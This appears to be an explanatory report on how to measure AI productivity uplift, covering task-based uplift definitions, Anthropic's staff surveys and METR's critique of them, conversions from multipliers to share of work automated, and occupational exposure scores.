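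- **Uplift in value** is the value of what a worker produces with AI, divided by the value of what they produced in the same time before.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the first two as

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Here *t* is the time task *j* takes and *x* is how many times the worker does it. The labels 0 and 1 mark the periods before AI and with AI.

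METR argues that the uplift in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Suppose AI lets someone do their old tasks 1.5 times as fast. They could do 1.5 times as much of each task, so the value of their work rises at least 1.5-fold, and by more if a different mix of tasks is better. Now suppose their new tasks would take three times as long without AI. Before AI, they could have done a third as much of this new work in the same time. They chose other work, which must have been worth at least a third of what they produce now, so value cannot have risen more than threefold.

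The proof assumes that doubling every output doubles the total value, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their time accordingly. METR notes that the order can reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in its first trial did, or if they use AI to learn it even when it makes them less productive now.

METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer who works eight hours a day and, before AI, wrote four documents and four pull requests a day, each taking an hour. AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5x. METR measures value as the square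 root of documents times pull requests, which increases by a factor of 1.41.

METR also works out the case where AI speeds up pull requests fivefold. The last row of the table extends the same assumptions to a twentyfold speed-up.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
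| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |

The gap between the measures widens as AI improves. From the top row to the bottom, uplift in value grows 3.2-fold, while uplift on new tasks grows sevenfold. A forecaster who mistakes uplift on new tasks for uplift in value will overestimate both its current level and its growth rate. The size of the gap depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. If documents and pull requests were useful only in equal numbers, all three measures would be the same.

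### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds little value. Suppose AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests, as before, and also cuts the time to build a custom dashboard from 20 hours to one. The engineer has a use for two dashboards, each worth 10% more than an hour of their other AI-assisted work.

| Task | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number before AI | Number with AI |
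|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Pull request | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Dashboard | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The new day's work would take 49 hours by hand, 40 of them for the dashboards, so uplift on new tasks rises to 6.1x, and the engineer could accurately say that AI lets them do their work six times as fast. Uplift in value rises only from 1.41x to 1.45x, because the dashboards replaced two hours of work that was almost as useful. Uplift on old tasks stays at 1.33x.

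Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much relative to the time they took. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and that they partly explain why people feel 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. But some of the work people used to skip was valuable. A tool worth 19 hours of someone's time was not worth building when it took 20 hours, but building it in one hour is a net gain of 18 hours.

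These definitions help explain why field measures give such different results. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzes work people did with AI, so its factors of up to 13x are uplift on new tasks. METR's late-2025 trial missed tasks that developers were unwilling to do without AI, which pushed its result toward uplift on old tasks. Respondents to METR's survey (2026) reported higher uplift in speed than in value, as the ordering predicts.

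An estimate based on the old task list can still be too high. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though using weights from before AI should make it too low. Each "task" in the official list of occupations is a group of tasks. Someone who translates one paragraph five times as fast with Claude does not necessarily translate everything five times as fast, and may now do more of the translation that suits Claude best.

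### Multipliers for a whole company

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how much AI helps the companies that build it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, lists four things that a claim about a company's productivity could mean:

- **Serial labor acceleration:** the company would be equally happy to give up AI if all its staff worked *X* times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
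- **Parallel labor acceleration:** it would be equally happy to give up AI if it had *X* times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken *X* times as long without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** for example, AI wrote 90% of the lines of code.

Current work acceleration is a whole company's uplift on new tasks, so it counts every Cadillac task in full. Serial labor acceleration is closer to uplift in value, because the company has to consider how much it would lose without AI.

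Greenblatt considers a serial multiplier worth much more than a parallel multiplier of the same size. Much research has to happen in order, with each experiment designed using the results of the last. Staff who think and write four times as fast finish the human part of that sequence in a quarter of the time. Four times as many staff can pursue more ideas at once, but each sequence takes about as long as before, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A company that would give up its AI in exchange for four times the staff might therefore also give it up for a speed-up of its existing staff well below fourfold.

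The share of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to interpret. A 90% share does not necessarily mean a tenfold speed-up, because people still spend time learning enough about the work to give instructions, and typing code was only one part of their jobs. Greenblatt expects that, under some ways of counting, a 90% share would produce far less than a tenfold serial acceleration.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

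Anthropic has asked its own employees about uplift several times.

| Date | Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models in use at the time | 132 | 1.5x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated in the system card | Geometric mean of about 4x |

Anthropic published the questionnaire for the first survey, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so outsiders can check the questions. Anthropic reported that employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. New tasks, some of which may have been valuable, therefore made up a good part of AI-assisted work even in 2025.

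The three figures do not form a reliable trend because the number of respondents and the type of average changed, and Anthropic may not have asked the same question each time. If half the staff reported 1x and half 16x, the geometric mean would be 4x and the ordinary mean 8.5x. The geometric mean for Opus 4.6 must be below its ordinary mean of 2.5x, so the reported rise to Mythos Preview was steeper in geometric means than the table shows.

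Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure in a February 2026 interview quoted in the comments on Greenblatt's post. He put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He may have meant the company's overall progress, which depends on more than its employees' speed.

### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the answers were weak evidence.

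The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if every participant chose it, the risk could be near zero or near 50%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening sentence that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. It followed up only with the five people who initially gave higher answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it read only summaries of them.

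These flaws would make a model look less capable, whereas the usual worry about uplift surveys is that people exaggerate how much AI helps them. The same employees could plausibly overstate its help and understate how close it is to replacing them. METR's trials also made it doubt that workers can judge how AI affects their own work. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on outside evidence, including months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

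METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted response. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

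### The dispute over the 4x figure

The 4x figure comes from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The company asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. It said that the answers varied widely and that an average of about 4x matched its own experience. It did not publish the wording of the question or the number of respondents.

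Anthropic argued that the 4x figure did not mean research was advancing four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the overall pace of progress would double only if uplift were about ten times higher. It also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different, and that in some cases the model had carefully carried out a person's plan.

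Greenblatt said one straightforward reading of the claim was 4x serial labor acceleration, which he thought very unlikely. If it were true, he would have moved his median date for the Automated Coder from 4 years away to 1.3 years away. He estimated about 1.55x for the whole company and 1.75x for research engineering, compared with 1.3x for Opus 4.5. He based this partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and called it a low-confidence guess.

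He also doubted that it would take a 40x uplift to double the pace of progress. He estimated that it would take about 5x if uplift meant serial labor acceleration, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x. A company whose staff all worked 40 times as fast would very likely more than double its progress. Anthropic's two statements make more sense if the 4x measured something weaker, such as current work acceleration.

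The two estimates are easier to reconcile on that reading. If Anthropic's employees overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the 4x estimate falls to about 2.7x. That is still about 1.7 times Greenblatt's 1.55x. The choice of definition alone could explain the remaining gap, since new-task uplift was more than four times value uplift in the dashboard example.

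Readers of Greenblatt's post suggested other reasons for the difference. One argued that speeding up the tightest bottleneck fourfold makes a company only as fast as its next-tightest bottleneck allows. The same reader thought people who have just received a new model remember the tasks it sped up and overlook the ones that now fill their day. Another replied that the company could move resources to the new bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed that individual speed-ups do not determine the speed of the whole company, but doubted this was the main reason.

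He objected most strongly to how little Anthropic had disclosed. Mythos Preview was not available to the public, so outsiders had almost no other direct evidence of its effect on AI research, and Anthropic's statement did not rule out a very radical change. He asked the company to publish the question and its own precise estimate, and suggested that an outside group interview employees who understood the different definitions.

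Anthropic published more about the survey in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the extra detail. The company has since described its productivity figures more cautiously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* adds that a survey of 130 employees gave an estimate of 4x, and that Anthropic believes the true number is somewhat lower.

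Anthropic published no uplift figure for its next frontier model, Mythos 5, and cited competitive reasons for limiting what it disclosed. It said AI assistance was still well short of doubling its pace of progress and helped mostly with carrying out engineering work, much less with research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company still put its research at less than twice its former speed, even though Claude wrote a large majority of its merged code.

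By October, the higher figure looked more plausible. Greenblatt had estimated that a 4x serial labor acceleration would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated a similar AI-driven speed-up, 1.7 times, from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. If Greenblatt's conversion is roughly right, Anthropic may have used newer models to reach about 4x serial labor acceleration within about six months of the Mythos Preview survey. But the conversion is uncertain, and METR's assessment allowed for a wide range of speed-ups.

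## From a productivity multiplier to a share of work automated

The milestones in AI forecasts depend on how much work still needs people. Trials and surveys produce productivity multipliers, such as 1.2x or 2x, which do not measure this directly. Converting a multiplier into a share of work automated requires a model of how the parts of a job fit together, and different models can give very different shares.

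### Amdahl's law

The simplest conversion is Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl was concerned with how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, but the arithmetic is the same for a job. Suppose a job takes one day without AI, and AI makes a share *f* of it *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *f* of a day and the faster part takes *f*/*s*, so the uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

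As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks toward zero and the uplift approaches 1/(1 − *f*). At that limit, people spend no time on AI's share of the job, so *f* is both the fraction automated and the fraction of working time that AI saves.

| Uplift | Fraction automated, if AI's share takes people no time | Share of the job affected, if AI makes it 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 4% | 5% |
| 1.2x | 17% | 21% |
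| 2x | 50% | 62.5% |
| 20x | 95% | Impossible (the maximum is 5x) |

In its late-2025 trial, METR estimated productivity multipliers of 1.04x for new recruits and about 1.2x for returning developers. The highest median for value uplift in METR's survey of technical workers was 2x. Lifland and colleagues associate the Automated Coder with about 20x.

A company with a 2x productivity multiplier is only a tenth of the way to 20x, but it has already automated 50% of its work, more than half of the 95% that 20x requires. A small uplift today is therefore weaker evidence for late timelines than it seems. Progress from there may be slower, though, because people's share of the work has to fall from 50% to 5%, and the remaining tasks are probably the ones AI does worst.

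AI can also do much of the work even when the uplift is low. If AI writes half the code but people take as long to check it as they would have taken to write it, *s* and the uplift are both 1. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the limiting formula would give a fraction automated of −19%. That result is meaningless because the formula leaves out the time people spend prompting and checking.

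### When tasks can replace one another

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one part of a job is useless without doing more of the others. In real jobs, more of one task can usually make up partly for less of another. For example, a researcher who can get analyses easily may run ten rough ones and spend less time planning each.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for left and right shoes and infinite for things that are interchangeable. A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into total output, and a constant-elasticity (CES) function uses the same σ throughout. If people divide their time so as to produce as much as possible, a CES function gives

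$$U = \left((1-f) + f\,s^{\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where *f* is the affected share of time before AI. Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes *U* = *s*^*f*, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which people keep spending the same share of their time on each task however fast AI makes it.

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates how much output rises when AI makes some tasks five times as fast. The answer depends on σ and on whether those tasks took 10% of the person's time before AI or take 10% now.

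| Elasticity σ | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

If tasks can easily substitute for one another, Amdahl's law overstates how much of the job AI affects. Under Amdahl's law, a 1.4x uplift from a fivefold speed-up would imply that AI affects 36% of the job, but the share is only 10% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 2.

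The right-hand column matters because usage data mostly describe how people spend their time now. If σ is zero, tasks that take up 10% of the day with AI would have taken up 36% before. Putting the current 10% into Amdahl's law would give a gain of 8.7%, when the true gain was 40%. If σ is 2, people have moved time toward the faster tasks, and a calculation based on current shares overstates the gain. Cunningham points out that researchers could work out σ, and therefore the gain, if they knew the shares both before and after AI.

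Even then, one value of σ may not suit very large speed-ups. Cunningham imagines a technology that makes gold 99% cheaper. People spend almost nothing on gold now, so the gain is negligible when measured by their current spending. If they later spent 1% of a year's income on gold, the same amount would have cost the whole year's income at the old price, so their income would seem to have doubled when measured by their new spending. How readily people switch to gold depends on its price, so σ changes as the price falls.

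Amdahl's law also assumes that only human work takes time, but AI researchers have to wait for training runs and experiments too. If human work takes half of a project's time and computing takes the other half, automating all the human work only doubles the pace, even though *f* is 100%. A company's overall speed-up can therefore badly understate how much of its staff's work AI does.

### Hulten's theorem and the 17% estimate

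Substitution hardly matters for small improvements. Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the activity's share times the percentage improvement. In Cunningham's figures, a 1.1x speed-up on half of a person's work raises output by 4.8% to 5.0% for every σ from zero to 2.

METR uses the theorem to explain Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of Claude's effect on productivity. Their 80% time saving on 11% of work is a fivefold speed-up, which is far from small. The calculation therefore treats it as a long series of small improvements, with the share fixed at 11% throughout:

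$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.177$$

This is the gain of about 17% measured in logarithms, or 19% as an ordinary percentage. The result depends largely on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the share stays fixed. The same two inputs give a gain of 10% under Amdahl's law and 44% if σ is 2.

Using weights from before AI biases the estimate downward, but grouping many activities into each official "task" could bias it upward by much more. If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a quarter of the time in those groups, the gain would fall to 4.5%. METR notes that if people switch enough between activities within each group, even an enormous speed-up on the observed requests could bring almost no gain in value.

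### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code from the 2021–2024 average to the second quarter of 2026. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR applied production functions to this figure to estimate the implied researcher uplift, by which he means serial labor acceleration.

He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does nothing for the other half of their work. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of the time share:

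$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

Nobody knows how easily code can replace thinking, writing and planning experiments, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8x the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
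| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes because the eightfold figure reflects both how fast people code and how long they spend on it. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much then requires a huge speed-up, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, they will code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output and gives almost the same uplift.

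Starting from coding speed would give a much less certain answer, because an eightfold speed-up in coding implies an uplift of 2.2x if σ is 0.5 and 4.5x if σ is 2.

The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the same formulas would give anything from 3.4x to 6.0x for σ between 0.5 and 2. Forecasters would have to be less confident in the method as output grows.

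The answer also depends heavily on the time share, which Kwa set at 50% because that was roughly the median value that people he asked found reasonable. At 30% the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9x, and at 70% it would be 4.3x. He acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary the share.

The eightfold figure is impossible under Amdahl's law, which treats other work as a strict bottleneck. If that work took half the time, eliminating coding time would only double people's output of everything, including code. Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace other work to a fair extent. A skeptic could instead keep the bottleneck assumption and conclude that most of the extra code is useless.

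### What the extra code is worth

Kwa considers three ways in which eight times as much code could overstate what researchers gained.

AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks in both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas uplift to 2.1x. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than a factor of two. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times with newer models that did not seem much wordier.

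The three output figures, which span about half a year, imply Cobb-Douglas uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. If padding inflated each figure by the same proportion, the ratios between the uplifts would not change.

Some of the new code may be barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks that Cunningham described. For example, Kwa's colleagues have built a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa suggests a lower limit on the value of such work. Most people at METR get a speed-up of less than 25x on it, so if they choose it over coding by hand, work that would take an hour by hand must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of ordinary coding. This limit is very low, and it assumes that people choose well.

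Kwa's model assumes that increases in code output reflect matching increases in research. If researchers write more code because it has become fun, or because their employer encourages it, output rises without a matching rise in research. He expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows, so it would distort an extrapolation more than a fixed amount of padding would.

He also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. His overall estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and any help with other work would add to it. If AI also made the non-coding half 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83x would become 3.2x.

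Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, agreed that 2x is plausible but thought Kwa put too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which implies an uplift of 1.6x. Rush also questioned who counts as a contributor. Kwa's data cannot settle the disagreement, but someone at Anthropic could narrow it by having reviewers remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and judge how much of the remaining code mattered.

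Kwa's 2.5x multiplier is hard to convert into a share of work automated. Under Amdahl's law it would correspond to 60% of the work, but in his model AI affects only coding, which was half of the job.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the effect with a Cobb-Douglas formula. If *L* is the serial labor acceleration and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases, the pace of progress changes by

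$$P = \frac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \frac{1}{3}$$

The first term is progress in algorithms, which Greenblatt takes to be two thirds of total progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With *L* at 4 and *C* at 1, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast, which gives Greenblatt's overall figure of 1.75.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, with the compute exponent equal to one minus the labor exponent. The table holds computing power fixed, and its last column uses Amdahl's law to convert the required labor speed-up into a share of work automated.

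| Exponent on labor | Pace of progress at 2.5x labor | Pace of progress at 4x labor | Labor speed-up needed to double progress | Fraction automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 21x | 95% |
| 0.55 | 1.4x | 1.8x | 5.3x | 81% |
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x | 73% |

Over this range, AI progress could double while people still do more than a quarter of the work, or only once researchers are about as fast as the Automated Coder would require. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development need to know which is closer, but surveys of uplift cannot show this.

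If labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes, a fixed supply of compute limits how fast progress can go. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and the same weights, even infinitely fast researchers would raise the pace only 1.8-fold without more compute. Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least for increases below about 30x. His formula gives only the immediate effect, before good ideas become harder to find.

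Kwa uses the same exponents but counts only algorithmic progress, so his threshold for a doubling is an uplift of 3.5x, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3x. He warns against being reassured by a high threshold, because computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, algorithmic research would move about five times as fast.

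### OpenAI's completed tasks

A company could avoid some of these conversions by recording which tasks its agents finish. OpenAI's estimates of this kind put the completion rate for two-to-four-hour research tasks at 46% in October and 23% in March.

If all research consisted of such tasks and checking took no time, those shares would give uplifts of 1.9x and 1.3x under Amdahl's law. But checking usually takes time. If a person spends 15 minutes per three-hour task giving instructions and checking the result, and then does the failed tasks by hand, the uplifts fall to 1.6x and 1.2x.

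Even 46% is probably not the fraction of work automated, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. The figure also excludes longer projects and meetings. On the other hand, an agent that completes most of a task before failing may still save time, which the completion rate doesn't count.

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If each kind of work were a whole job, the uplifts would be 4.8x and 1.3x. A person who used to split the day equally between them would get 2.1x, well below the average of the two multipliers, because writing inference code would now take up most of their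 time. OpenAI also tracks how its researchers spend their time. Comparable figures from before AI would show whether the researchers have moved toward the work that agents do well.

### A speed-up between two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares two generations of models. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

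The pilot didn't measure how fast people would have been without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, the median answer among the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed about it, Fable 5 would raise the uplift from 2x to 3.6x and the fraction automated from 50% to 72%. But this was one task with a clear numerical score, so the result is weak evidence about choosing what to research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

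METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on a whole company. A small team spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

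This is only partly a field measure. METR studied a real company at work, but the public estimate of the company's pace comes from benchmarks, mostly of tasks with clear answers. If benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work, they could exaggerate the acceleration too. The redacted evidence may not have this weakness, though METR says much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues calculated an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. Running Greenblatt's formula backward from that figure gives a labor acceleration of 3.7x, with 73% of work automated. METR's wider range for the overall pace, 1.3x to 3x, gives a labor acceleration of 1.7x to 9x, with 43% to 89% of work automated. Changing the formula's exponents would widen those ranges further.

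This is well above what Greenblatt expected. His April guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's labor acceleration implies progress only 1.2 times as fast. That is in line with his prediction of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either AI helps researchers much more than he thought, or other causes account for more of the acceleration than METR believes.

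Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues for the first explanation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that for overall progress to double, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally, researchers must then be four to nine times as fast. Sustaining the new pace requires an even larger speed-up because the easy ideas run out sooner, so she suggests an uplift of perhaps 10x today. By Amdahl's law, 10x means AI has automated 90% of the work, close to the 95% associated with the Automated Coder. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. These reports only weakly support her estimate, since people have overestimated their own speed-ups before and may be describing only the tasks they now do.

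Computing power is the main rival explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but experiments also use compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Accounting for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, increasing both labor and experiment compute 2.5-fold doubles the pace of progress, while increasing labor alone by that much raises it only 1.4-fold. If compute grows with labor, a doubled pace would therefore imply that 60% of the work is automated, compared with 81% if compute is fixed.

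A forecast depends partly on whether the extra compute can keep growing. AI assistance may have prompted the company to buy it, but a shortage of chips or money could stop the growth even if models kept improving.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI and how they allocate computing power. Together, those figures would remove much of the guesswork in the formula. The first figure could serve as the fraction automated only if it weighted each task by how long the task took people before AI. Otherwise, a company could raise its figure by having agents do more work that nobody would have done by hand.

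## Exposed occupations and work actually automated

Few employers outside the AI industry record how much of their work AI does, so economists who study the whole labor market often start from exposure. An occupation's exposure is an estimate of the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or perform, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Many office occupations have high exposure, yet overall employment and pay in them have changed little. Some people conclude from this that automation is further away than benchmarks suggest.

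### How researchers score exposure

Many studies use scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with O*NET, a US database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality, and gave one of three ratings:

- **E1:** the model could do this through an ordinary chat window.
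- **E2:** the model could do this only with extra software built around it.
- **E0:** the model could not do this.

The main score for an occupation is

$$\beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2$$

where E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each rating. Tasks that O*NET considers core to the job count twice as much as supplemental ones.

The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters 81% of the time about which ones belonged in E1. But both put only about 15% of tasks there, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Agreement was much better on whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software.

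The results depend heavily on whether that software is counted. According to the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The figure rises to 49% if tasks that also need the software (E2) count in full.

### A worked example

Consider a simplified elementary school teacher with four tasks. The ratings and hours are illustrative, and the real task list is much longer.

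| Task | Weight | Rating | Score | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan lessons | 2 | E1 | 1 | 5 |
| Grade homework | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Manage the classroom | 2 | E0 | 0 | 28 |
| Organize parent volunteers | 1 | E0 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted average is 3/7, so the teacher's exposure is 43%. But if AI halved the time for planning and grading, it would save only five of the 40 hours, a speedup of 1.14x. Exposure is much higher than the time saved because the score ignores how long each task takes and counts a task as fully exposed if AI halves its time.

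The score also doesn't show whether the school allows AI, what the grading software costs, or how long the teacher spends checking its marks. Raters estimated quality without testing it, and often without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. AI can also add work that isn't on the task list. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new AI-related work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

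Halving the time a task takes is also much less than automating it, so high exposure doesn't imply that full automation is close. If AI halved the time needed for every task in a job, exposure could be 100% while uplift was only 2x, far below the roughly 20x associated with the Automated Coder, a milestone that forecasters track.

### How much exposed work people do with AI

Anthropic combined these ratings with records of how people use its Claude models, and calls the result "observed exposure". A task counts if a language model could theoretically speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use where a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages across each occupation's tasks, weighted by working time.

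In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

The 33% is not the share of work that AI has automated. Collaborative use gets half weight, so the same figure could mean that Claude automates a third of the tasks or that it assists with two thirds of them. The measure also misses work people do with other companies' models, because Anthropic only has data on its own customers. But it counts a task once use of Claude for that task passes a threshold, even if most workers still do it without AI.

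Some exposed tasks do not appear in the data. Raters considered authorizing drug refills fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Anthropic suggests that model weaknesses, legal limits and the need for specialized software or human checks can keep usage below what is technically possible.

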